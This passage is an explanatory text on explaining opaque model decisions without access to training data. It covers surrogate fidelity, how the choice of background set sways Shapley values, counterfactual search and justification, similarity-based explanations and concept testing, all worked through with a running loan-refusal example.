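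A surrogate can also imitate a model as a whole. In the 1990s Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed Trepan, which fits a decision tree to a neural network's outputs and uses the network to label additional made-up inputs wherever the tree needs more cases. They measured the tree's fidelity, the share of test cases on which its output matches the network's. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a faithful surrogate also copies the network's mistakes.

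A user could submit 20 inputs to the lender's model, one for each combination of income from 2 to 6 and debt payments from 1 to 4. The model refuses five of them. A tree that refuses everyone with debt payments above 2.5 and income below 3.5 agrees with the model on 19 of the 20, a fidelity of 95%. Moving the income limit to 4.5 gives another tree with the same fidelity. The two trees disagree on the two inputs with an income of 4 and debt payments of 3 or 4, and each tree differs from the model on one of those inputs.

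Fidelity figures also need a baseline. A surrogate that approves everybody would agree with the lender's model on 15 of the 20 inputs, or 75%. If most of the test cases had low debts, its fidelity would be even higher. A user without the training data also has to supply the test cases.

Baehrens and colleagues used a surrogate with the same form as the lender's model, a vote among cases weighted by similarity. Each case voted for the label the classifier had given it, and they chose the kernel width that minimized disagreements with the classifier. For a classifier of iris species, the surrogate had an error of 3%. Its gradients showed that two species differed from a third in opposite ways, one having smaller petals and the other larger ones. A list of important features for the whole model would have shown only that petal size mattered.

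A surrogate that agrees with the original model on every test case may still use different features. Critics raised this objection in the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. If two features always occur together in the test cases, a surrogate tree can use one while the model uses the other.

### The comparison determines the answer

The choice of background set can reverse an explanation based on Shapley values. This table shows the refused applicant's values with each past borrower as the only background case, and then with all five together.

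| Background | Average score of the background | Credit to income | Credit to debt payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005 | +0.118 | +0.312 |
| B | 0.018 | 0 | +0.416 |
| C | 0.976 | 0 | −0.542 |
| D | 0.993 | −0.559 | 0 |
| E | 1.000 | −0.283 | −0.283 |
| All five | 0.598 | −0.145 | −0.019 |

The refusal is attributed entirely to income when the applicant is compared with D, and entirely to debt payments when the comparison is with C. Both rows use the same model and applicant, and the arithmetic is exact. The explanations are opposite because the applicant has the same debt payments as D and the same income as C, and a feature that is the same for two people cannot account for a difference between their scores.

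Both explanations are true of the model, since the applicant would get the loan with either D's income or C's debt payments. But one would lead the applicant to try to raise their income, and the other to reduce their debt payments. Albini and colleagues note that US credit rules require lenders to name the key factors behind an adverse decision, and a lender that chooses the background set has considerable freedom over which factors to name.

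Averaging over all five borrowers assigns almost no credit to debt payments, but this isn't a neutral answer. The applicant's debts look good next to A's and B's and bad next to C's and E's, and these differences nearly cancel out. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point.

Standard software would estimate the values in the last row, but the applicant can't calculate them because they require the lender's records. Using a few acquaintances as the background set would give correct values for a different comparison. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a way to estimate Shapley values from a table of inputs and predictions without access to the model. Its program was trained on many synthetic datasets with known Shapley values, so its estimates for a real lender depend on how closely the lender's model resembles the synthetic ones.

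### Results change with the sample

Companies that have the training data usually take only a sample of it as the background set, and the results depend on which sample they take. If a program drew A, C and E from the five borrowers, it would report −0.055 for income and −0.171 for debt payments. If it drew B, D and E, it would report −0.281 for income and +0.045 for debt payments. The main reason reported for the refusal would change from debt payments to income between the two runs.

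Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, measured this effect with a small neural network that predicted deaths among intensive-care patients. For each sample size from 100 to 1,000, they drew 100 background sets and recalculated the SHAP values. The values varied much less with larger samples. For age, the variance summed over patients fell from 153 with 100 background cases (the number SHAP's documentation suggests) to 11 with 1,000.

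The feature rankings were less stable. Yuan and colleagues scored how often neighboring features kept the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score rose only from 0.43 to 0.64. Features near the top and bottom of the ranking moved less than those in the middle. They recommend using the largest practical background set, perhaps the whole training set, which isn't an option for someone without access to that data.

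Hwang and colleagues found similar problems in credit data. In one example, a model confidently refused a loan. The first run of SHAP listed the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan length as the top factors. A second run on the same model and applicant listed savings, the checking account and credit history. Stability varied by dataset. For one type of neural network, the top feature kept its place in about 96% of runs on two smaller datasets, but on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers it differed in 43% of pairs of runs.

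Stable results can also be misleading. Some programs replace the background set with a few typical cases found by clustering. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs agree much more closely, but on the large credit dataset the top three features often differed from those obtained with the full training data. Using typical cases changes the comparison, so runs can agree with each other without matching the full-data results.

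### Choosing what to compare with

Albini and colleagues argue that the background set should depend on the question being asked. Comparing an applicant with the whole training set shows how they differ from borrowers in general, which may interest the lender's own developers. A refused applicant more often wants to know what distinguishes them from similar people who got the loan. To show this, Albini and colleagues use nearby cases that received the other decision. In the loan example, the nearest such case is C, so the explanation for the refusal is debt payments.

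Albini and colleagues also give each feature a direction by checking whether its values in the background cases are higher or lower than in the case being explained. Without it, an applicant can't tell from a Shapley value of −0.542 for debt payments whether to raise or lower them. In tests with tree-based models on three public datasets, the method did better than other choices of background at suggesting changes that would overturn a decision. The researchers designed the measure of success as well as the method, so the tests are decent evidence of the method's value to applicants who want a different decision, but weaker evidence of its value to anyone else.

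Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, are more concerned with how far the filled-in cases stray from the model's training data. In their loan example, the applicant is 35 and the table also records a life stage. Filling in the life stage from a 63-year-old creates a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". The training data included nobody like this, so the model's output may be arbitrary. Standard SHAP ranked life stage as the main factor in the prediction. When Lee and colleagues allowed only possible combinations, life stage scored zero and age ranked first.

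They tested this with an artificial model that used only age for real people but gave different outputs for impossible ones. Nearly a third of the feature sets in standard SHAP produced impossible people. The stronger the artificial effect, the more often SHAP ranked life stage above age, although life stage had no effect on any real person's score. Two methods that use statistics to estimate realistic combinations reduced the problem but did not remove it. Sarpong and Commey describe a related attack, in which a developer trains a model to discriminate among real applicants but not artificial ones, so that its SHAP explanations look harmless.

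The two proposals are compatible, since one concerns which people to compare with and the other which combinations of features to allow. A user without the training data can follow the first fairly well with reference data. The second is harder because, although the user can rule out impossible combinations such as an elderly 35-year-old, they can't tell whether the training data included many people with, say, both high incomes and heavy debts.

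### What an attribution does not establish

Inferring from the −0.542 for debt payments that paying off some debt will raise the score can be no better than guessing, as *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's credit depends only on its own function.

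The theorem considers any two ways in which a model might behave near the input, such as the score rising or falling with debt. A user has to decide between them from the attribution alone. Sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed success rates when one or the other behavior is the true one, taking the worst case over all models that behave that way. The theorem states that:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

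A coin toss meets this bound exactly. The bound holds because, for any behavior near the input and any attribution, some model has both. Suppose another lender's model gave the same scores as this one at debt payments of exactly 2 and 3, but its scores rose with debt between 2.9 and 3.1. The comparison with C would still give −0.542, but paying off a little debt would lower the score.

The theorem assumes that the model could be flexible enough to bend in this way, which is true of neural networks, and that the background set includes cases away from the input. It doesn't apply if the user knows the model is linear. For the linear loan rule in the previous section, debt payments get −0.28 against C, which is exactly the effect of one more unit of debt. For the lender's actual model, the all-borrower background gives debt payments −0.019. A user might conclude that debt payments hardly matter,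 but cutting them from 4 to 2 at the applicant's income raises the score from 0.018 to 0.976.

Because a worst-case theorem may not describe typical models, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets and used attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Guesses based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data but not on images.

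Their remedy is to query the model repeatedly. In one example, a user wants to know whether 10 pixels of a possible watermark affect the output, and knows a limit on how fast the output can change. About 20,000 queries would detect an effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. By the earlier estimate, SHAP may use even more to explain one prediction.

Different attribution methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can order every pair of features while being both faithful to each model and stable across equally good models. Averaging over many models makes the ranking more stable, but the applicant wants to know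 about the one model that refused the loan.

In light of these results, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that SHAP scores can be so misleading that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on them. *The Explanation Game* (2025) accepts that existing SHAP scores are unsuitable where rigor matters most, but proposes keeping Shapley's formula and replacing the definition of v(S) with a logic-based one that avoids the known flaws.

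Sarpong and Commey defend the existing methods. They think an attribution should depend on the baseline, and that this is a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the one true answer. They also find it unsurprising for two methods to disagree when the methods calculate different quantities. Before treating a disagreement as real, they would check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, use the same baseline and the same rule for missing features, and have small sampling errors.

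This answers the complaint about C and D well, since each explanation is correct for its own comparison. It does not answer Bilodeau and colleagues, whose theorem applies even when the user knows the baseline. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, take an intermediate position. They regard an attribution as a summary statistic of a model, much as an average summarizes a dataset, and think it is usable only if people know which question it answers. In their view, most attributions do not meet this condition, because methods that are all said to measure importance give very different results.

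With a single background case and two features, the value of −0.542 is the difference between the scores of two people who differ only in their debts. With 20 features and 100 background cases, the same formula averages over a huge number of mixtures of people, so a value of −0.05 is much harder to interpret.

### Choosing and reporting reference data

A user who has to supply the background set can limit these problems by working in the following order.

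1. Write the question as a comparison. "Why did the lender refuse me and approve people who earn about the same?" calls for approved people with similar incomes. An auditor asking how a group differs from applicants in general needs a broad sample of applicants.
2. Collect cases that fit the question and submit them to the model. Whether they belong in an "approved" group depends on this model's answers, so another lender's approvals don't count.
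3. Look at some of the filled-in combinations before trusting the results, and exclude any that could not describe a real person.
4. Use all the reference cases if possible. If the software takes samples, run it several times and record the range of values and any changes in the top features.
5. Repeat the analysis with a second set that a reasonable critic might prefer. If a feature changes sign or rank, report that its role depends on the comparison. Standard scores for faithfulness may not settle which set is better: *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to models of physical systems, found that the choice of baseline made no meaningful difference to its faithfulness results.
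6. If the conclusion is that changing a feature would change the decision, submit the changed input and see.
7. Report the attribution together with the method, the output it explains, the rule for missing features, the source and number of reference cases, the reason for choosing them, their average score and the number of runs.

The applicant could do this with the friend who has the same income, has debt payments of 2, and got a loan from the same lender. With query access, the applicant might write: "My score is 0.542 lower than that of one approved borrower, who scored 0.976. Shapley values credit the whole difference to debt payments. I chose this borrower because our incomes are the same, which guaranteed that income would get zero credit."

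## Changing the input until the decision changes

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that gets a different decision, so it shows how much debt the applicant would have to pay off to get the loan. Shapley values can attribute the refusal to debt payments, but they don't give that amount. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) recommended giving people counterfactual explanations for all automated decisions. Each explanation names some features and the values that would have produced a different score if everything else had stayed the same. The recipient doesn't need to understand how the model works.

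### How the search works

Training holds the past cases fixed and adjusts the weights. A counterfactual search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Wachter and colleagues look for the changed input x′ that solves:

min over x′, max over λ: λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f is the model's score, y′ is the score the person wants and d measures distance. The first term penalizes missing the target and the second penalizes moving far from the original. λ sets the balance between them, and the program keeps raising it until the score is close enough to the target.

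The distance is:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is how far a typical case lies from the median for feature k. Dividing by it makes a given change count for less in a feature that varies a lot from person to person. Among the five past borrowers, the MAD is 1 for both income and debt payments, so the distance is the change in income plus the change in debt payments.

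Measuring distance as the sum of absolute differences tends to produce sparse explanations, which change only a few features. In the loan model, the closest counterfactual by this measure lowers debt payments by 0.068 and leaves income alone. Straight-line distance would give a less convenient counterfactual, which raises income by about 120 and lowers debt payments by 0.066.

A poor choice of distance can also produce impossible values. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes to each student's inputs that would produce an average prediction. With unscaled squared distance, the search gave one student a grade average of −1.6 and another 8.4. It also assigned fractional values to race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1. Scaling the features fixed the grades.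 For race, they ran the search once with each permitted value and kept the result closer to the student's original data.

The search can settle on different answers depending on where it starts. Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result, but they suggest that the others can serve as a diverse set of explanations. A person who can't act on one explanation may be able to act on another.

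### Why query access is enough

The search needs only the model's output f(x′), which a query returns. Access to the weights makes the search faster, because gradients indicate how to change the input, but trial and error also works. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) points out that counterfactual claims about a model are easier to establish than most causal claims, since anyone who can change the input can observe what happens to the output.

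The applicant could find the threshold without seeing scores. Suppose the lender's website only approves or refuses, and it refuses at an income of 30,000 and approves at 40,000. The applicant tries 35,000, then 32,500 if that is approved, and keeps halving the gap between the highest refusal and the lowest approval. Ten such queries locate the threshold to within about 10.

Only the scaling requires a set of cases. A user can calculate the MADs from reference data, but this may change which counterfactual is closest. If incomes in the reference data varied more than five times as much as debt payments, the applicant's closest counterfactual would change income instead of debt payments.

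### Many true answers to one refusal

If debt payments stay at 9,000 a year, the lender's decision changes when income rises from 30,000 to about 33,300. If income stays at 30,000, the decision changes when debt payments fall to roughly 8,800 a year.

Both statements are true of the model. The debt counterfactual shows that the applicant was very close to approval and could get it by paying off a small debt. The income counterfactual shows that a higher income would also lead to approval, which matters to somebody who can't reduce their debt payments but expects a raise. Neither establishes which feature was "the" reason for the refusal. Saving 200 a year sounds easier than earning 3,300 more, but the model contains no information about how hard either would be for the applicant.

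The income counterfactual is also poor advice. The lender records debt payments as a share of income, so keeping that feature at 3 while income rises to 33,300 would mean paying about 10,000 toward debts. If an applicant got a raise and kept paying 9,000, both features would improve, and a raise of about 600 would be enough to change the decision.

This is a simple case of an objection by Karimi and colleagues, which Huang and Grote (2026) discuss in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. The objection is that searching for the nearest counterfactual treats features as independent, although changing one often changes others. Karimi and colleagues would instead search for the smallest action that gets the desired decision, using a causal model to work out how that action affects other features.

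Wachter and colleagues anticipated the problem and defended leaving causes out. They argued that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public, and that one use of counterfactuals is to find mistakes in a person's records, where an error in one feature needn't affect the others. If a clerk had mistyped the applicant's income, for example, it would be reasonable to assume that the other features were unaffected. The defense is much weaker when the applicant wants to know what to do next. The applicant can work out how a change in income would affect the debt ratio by arithmetic alone, but predicting how a new job would affect savings takes evidence about the world.

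Even with only two features, the decision about the applicant flips along a curve of combinations, and real models have many more features. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares the explanations that ten counterfactual algorithms produce for one person in an Australian credit dataset, and they vary widely. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), methods disagree particularly when they optimize for different measures of quality.

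Whoever picks the counterfactual has some power over the person who receives it. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) gives the example of a lender that offers loans at several interest rates. The lender has to pick a rate and explain what would have earned it for the applicant, and it could pick the most profitable one.

Huang and Grote would let people submit a limited number of their own counterfactuals, partly so that they can look for grounds to contest a decision. They would limit the number because unrestricted queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. This seems a sensible compromise, but a few queries can test only a few combinations of features. Huang and Grote describe a hiring model that might still reject an applicant if only their race or only their sex were different, but accept them if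 both were different. Testing every combination of 20 features would take more than a million queries, even with only one alternative value for each.

### Counterfactuals with no past case behind them

Some counterfactuals are unlike anything in the model's training data. Suppose another lender's model makes the same decisions as this one, except that it also approves people with incomes between 31,000 and 32,000 and debt payments between 3.0 and 3.1. No past borrower falls within both ranges, and the approvals there are an accident of the fitting. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that earning 1,000 more would have secured the loan, even though earning 3,000 more would not have.

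In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if an unbroken path connects it to a training case that the model predicts correctly, and every point on the path gets the same prediction as the counterfactual. The counterfactual in the pocket is not justified, because every path out of the pocket crosses a region of refusals. Both counterfactuals for the original lender are justified. A straight line connects the one with debt payments of 2.93 to borrower C, and another connects the one with an income of 33,400 to borrower D, and neither line crosses a refusal.

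A computer can't check every point on a path, so Laugel and colleagues test a single input x with a chain of points, each within a small distance ε of the next.

1. Find the nearest training case that belongs to the other class and that the model predicts correctly. Draw a ball around x that just reaches it.
2. Sample many points evenly inside the ball, query the model on each, and keep the ones that the model puts in the other class. These are all counterfactuals for x.
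3. Link any two of these points, or a point and the training case, if they are less than ε apart. Every point with a chain to the training case is justified.
4. The remaining groups might connect to training cases further away. Widen the search, one training case at a time, until each group either joins one or stops growing. Groups that never join are unjustified.

The researchers ran this on four datasets, mostly with random forests of 200 trees. They then took the inputs for which more than a quarter of the sampled counterfactuals were unjustified, and checked what three existing search methods returned for them.

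| Dataset and model | Inputs with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Justified share of returned counterfactuals, high-risk inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, forest | 41% | 63–70% |
| Half-moons (synthetic), forest | 37% | 67–83% |
| Boston house prices, forest | 63% | 84–100% |
| Boston house prices, support vector machine | 29% | 93–100% |
| Criminal reoffending, forest | 81% | 94–98% |

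Between 29% and 81% of inputs had at least one unjustified counterfactual in their neighborhood, which is common enough to worry about. The last column is less alarming overall than its low of 63%, because the worst results came from a small flower dataset and a synthetic one. On the reoffending data, where the pockets were most widespread, at least 94% of the returned counterfactuals were justified even for high-risk inputs. Methods that looked for confident predictions or changed few features did somewhat better than one that looked for the nearest point. These are small, low-dimensional problems, and the rates for a large neural network could be quite different.

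Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression and one-nearest-neighbor classifiers can't, by design, have unjustified counterfactuals. Testing for justification can rule out a pocket with no past cases in it, but it can't identify a spurious signal. If the clinician's pneumonia detector relied on a label in the corner of the X-ray, changing the label could give a justified counterfactual, because many training images would have the same label and diagnosis.

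An unjustified counterfactual is still true of the model. If the applicant earned exactly 1,000 more, the other lender would approve the loan, at least until it retrained its model. But the counterfactual isn't evidence of anything the model learned from past borrowers.

With images, the same search produces adversarial examples, in which changes too small for a person to notice flip the prediction. Wachter and colleagues suggest this happens because the altered pictures fall slightly outside the space of real images. They do not consider counterfactuals reliable for images without further research. The clinician might get back an X-ray that looks identical to the original and learn nothing about the lungs.

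A counterfactual can be connected to the training data and still be far from it. In *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019), Laugel, Lesot and colleagues therefore add a measure of distance. They divide the distance from a counterfactual to the nearest correctly predicted case of its class by the distance from that case to its own nearest neighbor in the class. For one iris flower, the counterfactuals from two methods scored 0.82 and 12.98, so the second was far from any real flower.

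Both checks start from the training data, which an outsider doesn't have. The path test requires the training cases and their true labels, which show which cases the model gets right. Laugel and colleagues conclude that using the training cases "remains necessary", although they accept that it isn't always possible.

### Making counterfactuals realistic

Much of the work since then has aimed to restrict the search to inputs that could plausibly occur. The usual approach is to fit a second model that estimates how common each kind of input is, and to penalize rare ones. Some methods use a generative model to produce the counterfactual.

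Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, compared 14 methods on 18 datasets and found that none was best at everything. Two methods that use generative models, PPCEF and CCHVAE, nearly always flipped the decision and produced realistic counterfactuals. CADEX and Wachter and colleagues' original method found closer counterfactuals, but these could fall in regions with little data. DiCE changed the fewest features. Running times ranged from under a second to nearly eight minutes.

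*PAR* (2026) found the same tension between closeness and realism in credit and income data. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) searches in a compressed representation of the data and gets results that are more realistic but further from the original.

The applicant's friend, who has the same income but debt payments of 2, is about as realistic as a counterfactual can be, because the friend is a real person whose loan the lender approved. But matching the friend would mean cutting debt payments by 3,000 a year, when a cut of 200 would be enough for approval. An applicant who thought they had to match the friend would pay off about 15 times as much debt as necessary.

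These methods need data to model what is realistic, so they don't solve the outsider's problem. Furman and colleagues fit their model to the training cases. Scoring can also depend on training cases. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) measures implausibility as the average distance to those in the new class. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a generative method that respects correlations and causal relations between features, but it works directly from the training data without using the trained model, so someone would still have to query the model to see whether the suggestions change the decision.

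A user could instead fit such a model to reference data to learn which inputs are common among their own cases. This would help avoid absurd advice, but it would not show where the lender had data.

Another option, available only to a developer, is to change the model being explained. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) trains models to produce more plausible counterfactuals. Implausibility fell by only around 10% on three real tabular datasets but by almost 60% on a synthetic one, with no significant effect on two other datasets.

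### Do counterfactuals give causal understanding?

Some reviewers have doubted that counterfactuals tell people what caused a decision. *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (Baron 2023) addresses this question using a definition of causation from Judea Pearl and James Woodward. A feature is a cause of the output, under this definition, if some change to it would change the output while every other feature is held at its actual value. This concerns causes within the model only, so debt payments can cause the model to refuse a loan whether or not debts cause people to default.

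A counterfactual that changes one feature clearly meets the definition, since it is an example of the change the definition requires. Many counterfactuals change several features at once, and Baron treats each such group of features as a single variable. He concludes that counterfactual explanations always give some causal information.

I think this guarantee is weaker than it sounds.

If changing several features together flips a decision, they count as a joint cause even when one of them had no effect. For example, if lowering an applicant's debt payments and changing their phone number together flip the decision, the phone number counts as part of the cause. Anyone who can query the model can check for this by restoring the changed features to their original values one at a time and resubmitting. If the decision stays flipped, that change was unnecessary.

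Baron also argues that the method can't guarantee complete information, because it looks for the closest counterfactuals and may leave out causes that take a larger change to reveal. In the loan model, the closest counterfactual changes only debt payments, although income also meets the definition. In Baron's more troubling example, a bank designs its distance measure so that a change of race always counts as further away than any other change, which means race could decide the outcome without ever appearing in an explanation.

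This can happen without any bad intent. In the law school experiment, the counterfactuals for the two Black students changed their race to white as well as their exam scores, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students changed only exam scores, so a white student who saw only their own explanation would have seen no sign that the same network depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

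Baron proposes supplementing the usual search with direct tests of the inputs, without requiring that changes be small. This is practical for a user who suspects a particular feature. The user changes that feature alone, tries its full range of values, and then tries it in combination with the few other features most likely to matter. Ruling out every possible cause is rarely feasible because there are too many combinations to test.

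### Searching without the training data

A user who can query the model can recover part of what the training data would have provided. The search should start from several points, since one run may find only one of the changes that would alter the decision. Before trusting a result, the user should discard changes that nobody could make and correct for features that move together, such as income and debt ratio. In an experiment on diabetes risk, Wachter and colleagues kept every feature within its range in the training data. A user without that data can take the ranges from their reference data or from published statistics.

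The next step is to query many inputs around the counterfactual. Suppose a lender's model approves a narrow pocket of incomes around 31,000 but refuses incomes just above it. An applicant who finds that an income of 31,000 gets the loan can then try 31,500, 32,500 and 33,000. The model refuses the last two, which strongly suggests that the first result was a quirk. With many features, there are far more directions to try, and queries can miss a narrow pocket.

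With reference data, the applicant can run a rough version of Laugel and colleagues' path test by submitting a series of inputs with debt payments between 2.93 and the friend's 2, keeping income at 30,000. The original lender approves all of them, so the counterfactual appears to lie in the same region as a real approved borrower. If the friend has repaid the loan, the model's prediction for the friend was correct. Even then, the counterfactual isn't necessarily justified in the strict sense, because the friend may not resemble anyone in the lender's records. A refusal along the way wouldn't rule out a connection either, because the path is allowed to bend.

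A user can test an explanation's stability by changing the original input slightly, repeating the search, and checking whether the explanation changes much. The result is harder to interpret. Laugel and colleagues point out that a large change may reflect a real bend in the model's decision boundary, and that a method that gave everyone the same wrong explanation would be perfectly stable. Instability is a reason to run more queries near the input before drawing any conclusion.

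A counterfactual may also stop working when the model is updated. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that counterfactuals found on one model often fail on others that are about equally good. This happens with the straight-line loan rule, fitted to the same five borrowers. Debt payments of 2.93 get the loan from the lender's current model but score 0.4996 under the straight-line rule, just short of approval. At 2.8, or 8,400 a year, the score is 0.63 under the current model and 0.54 under the straight-line rule, so an applicant who can reduce payments to that level would get the loan under either model.

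## Comparing the case with examples and concepts the user supplies

Doctors often justify a diagnosis by recalling a patient with the same symptoms, and a lender could justify a refusal by describing an earlier borrower with similar finances who defaulted. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues argue in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (2020) that such explanations are easy to follow even for people who know little about machine learning, because people also rely on past experience to make decisions. They cite a report that similar cases gave users more confidence in a model's predictions than lists of contributing features did.

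People who feel more confident about a model may not understand it better. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict an image classifier's output. Participants were right 60% of the time with example images and 65% with an explanation that listed eight concepts, a small difference given how much individual results varied.

A search for similar cases normally uses the training data, because only those cases shaped the model. A user without that data can search their own cases, test whether the model responds to a concept for which they have examples, or generate examples with a program.

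### Ranking the user's own cases

To find which supplied examples resemble the case, the user needs a measure of similarity. The simplest measures compare inputs directly, such as two people's incomes and debts or the pixels of two X-rays, and require no access to the model. If the model is a neural network and the user has its weights, the user can run both cases through it and compare their representations in a hidden layer (any layer between the input and the output).

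The user can also compare the gradients of the error on the two cases, much as the path kernel compares gradients of the score. Calculating the error requires a label, so the user needs to know the outcome of each reference case. For the case being explained, the user takes the model's own decision as the label.

The formula for comparing two lists of numbers also matters. The dot product is the sum of products that made D the borrower most similar to the applicant under a linear model. It favors cases with large numbers, so it scores an exact copy of the applicant (18) lower than D (24). Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing the dot product by the magnitudes of both lists, which gives the copy 1, B 0.990 and D 0.970.

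Hanawa and colleagues compared 14 measures on two image, two text and two tabular datasets. They first checked whether each measure ranked cases differently for a trained model than for one with random weights, since a measure that ranks them the same way ignores what the model learned. They then counted how often the top-ranked case belonged to the class the model predicted. For a stricter test, they randomly merged the original classes into two large ones, trained models to tell them apart, and counted how often the top-ranked case came from the same original class as the case being explained. The table shows some of the results.

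| Measure | Depends on what the model learned | Same class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs | No | 62% | 64% |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Yes | 89% | 64% |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Not on every dataset | 87% | 74% |
| Influence function | Yes | 37% | 31% |
| Dot product of gradients | Yes | 70% | 40% |
| Cosine of gradients | Yes | 99.6% | 75% |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend comparing cases by the cosine between their gradients. Influence functions did badly because a few training cases with very large gradients ranked highest for many different inputs. But influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training case, which is different from how closely it resembles the input.

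The 99.6% is weaker evidence than it looks because the measure uses the labels. For a logistic regression without a constant term, the measure equals the cosine between the two cases' prediction errors times the cosine between their inputs. With two classes, the first factor is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they don't. If the lender used such a model, B would score 0.990 for the refused applicant and C would score −0.981, although C is just as close to the applicant. A user who looked only at the top of this ranking would never see a similar borrower who repaid. The stricter test is better evidence because matching labels alone did no better than chance there. However, the cosine of gradients barely beat the cosine across all hidden layers in that test.

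All these tests searched the models' own training data. The calculation is the same for cases from elsewhere, but the success rates could be lower if those cases come from a different population.

Cases that the user supplies did not cause the decision, however high they rank, because they played no part in setting the model's weights. They resemble the decision's basis in that the model handles them much as it handles the case being explained. Removing an acquaintance just like B from the applicant's own list would change nothing, even though removing B from the lender's records would get the applicant the loan.

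A search for the nearest cases also returns something even if nothing in the collection is similar to the input. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, therefore consider a search within a fixed distance of the input, in one or more layers of the network. If every case within that distance has the predicted label, the verdict is "I know". If the labels conflict, it is "I may know", and if no case supports the prediction, it is "I don't know". Among the five past borrowers, a search within a distance of 1 of the applicant finds B, who defaulted, and C, who repaid, so the verdict is "I may know". A search within a distance of 0.5 finds nobody, so the verdict is "I don't know".

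Virani and colleagues search the training data, so an empty result suggests that the model is extrapolating. But when users search their own examples, an empty result may only mean that they have too few cases.

This approach doesn't require the user to suspect any particular feature, but it can mislead if the collection is one-sided. Suppose the clinician's archive includes portable X-rays only for patients too ill to leave their beds. The nearest matches for a new portable X-ray would then mostly come from very sick patients, whether the model relies on the lungs or on the look of a portable image.

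### Similar in what respect?

Hüllermeier objects that users are unlikely to accept one case as an explanation of another if they cannot understand why the two count as similar. Hüllermeier also asks how similar a case must be to explain anything, since distances often have no natural scale.

The objection applies most strongly to the measures that did best in the tests. A person can compare two incomes by eye, but that comparison ignores the model. Comparing gradients or hidden layers does take the model into account, but a clinician can't learn what two X-rays have in common from a cosine of 0.98 between two lists of thousands of numbers.

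A user with query access can partly answer the objection by swapping features between the two cases. Suppose the lender also refused an acquaintance with an income of 2 and debt payments of 4. The model scores the acquaintance at 0.005 and the applicant at 0.434, so the acquaintance is a much clearer refusal. The applicant would score 0.212 with the acquaintance's income and 0.018 with the acquaintance's debt payments, so the difference in debt payments affects the score more than the difference in income.

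### Testing for a concept

Another approach starts from a property that a person can name. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method of this kind. In one example, the user wants to know whether stripes matter to a network that recognizes zebras.

The user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations, which are the numbers that a chosen hidden layer produces. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing toward the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector v. For each picture x of a zebra, the sensitivity to stripes is:

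S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations, and h is the rest of the network, which turns them into a score for "zebra". S(x) measures how fast that score rises as the activations move a little in the direction of stripes. The result for the whole class is the share of pictures with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

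These pictures need not come from the training data, and 30 examples were enough for some concepts. But the method requires access to the model's weights, because queries return neither activations nor the gradient of h.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. They halve the usual significance threshold to allow for multiple tests, and discard concepts that fail the test.

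To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. The captions were more reliable for some networks than for others. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it had relied on the captions, and the TCAV scores closely matched this. The researchers also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. The participants correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

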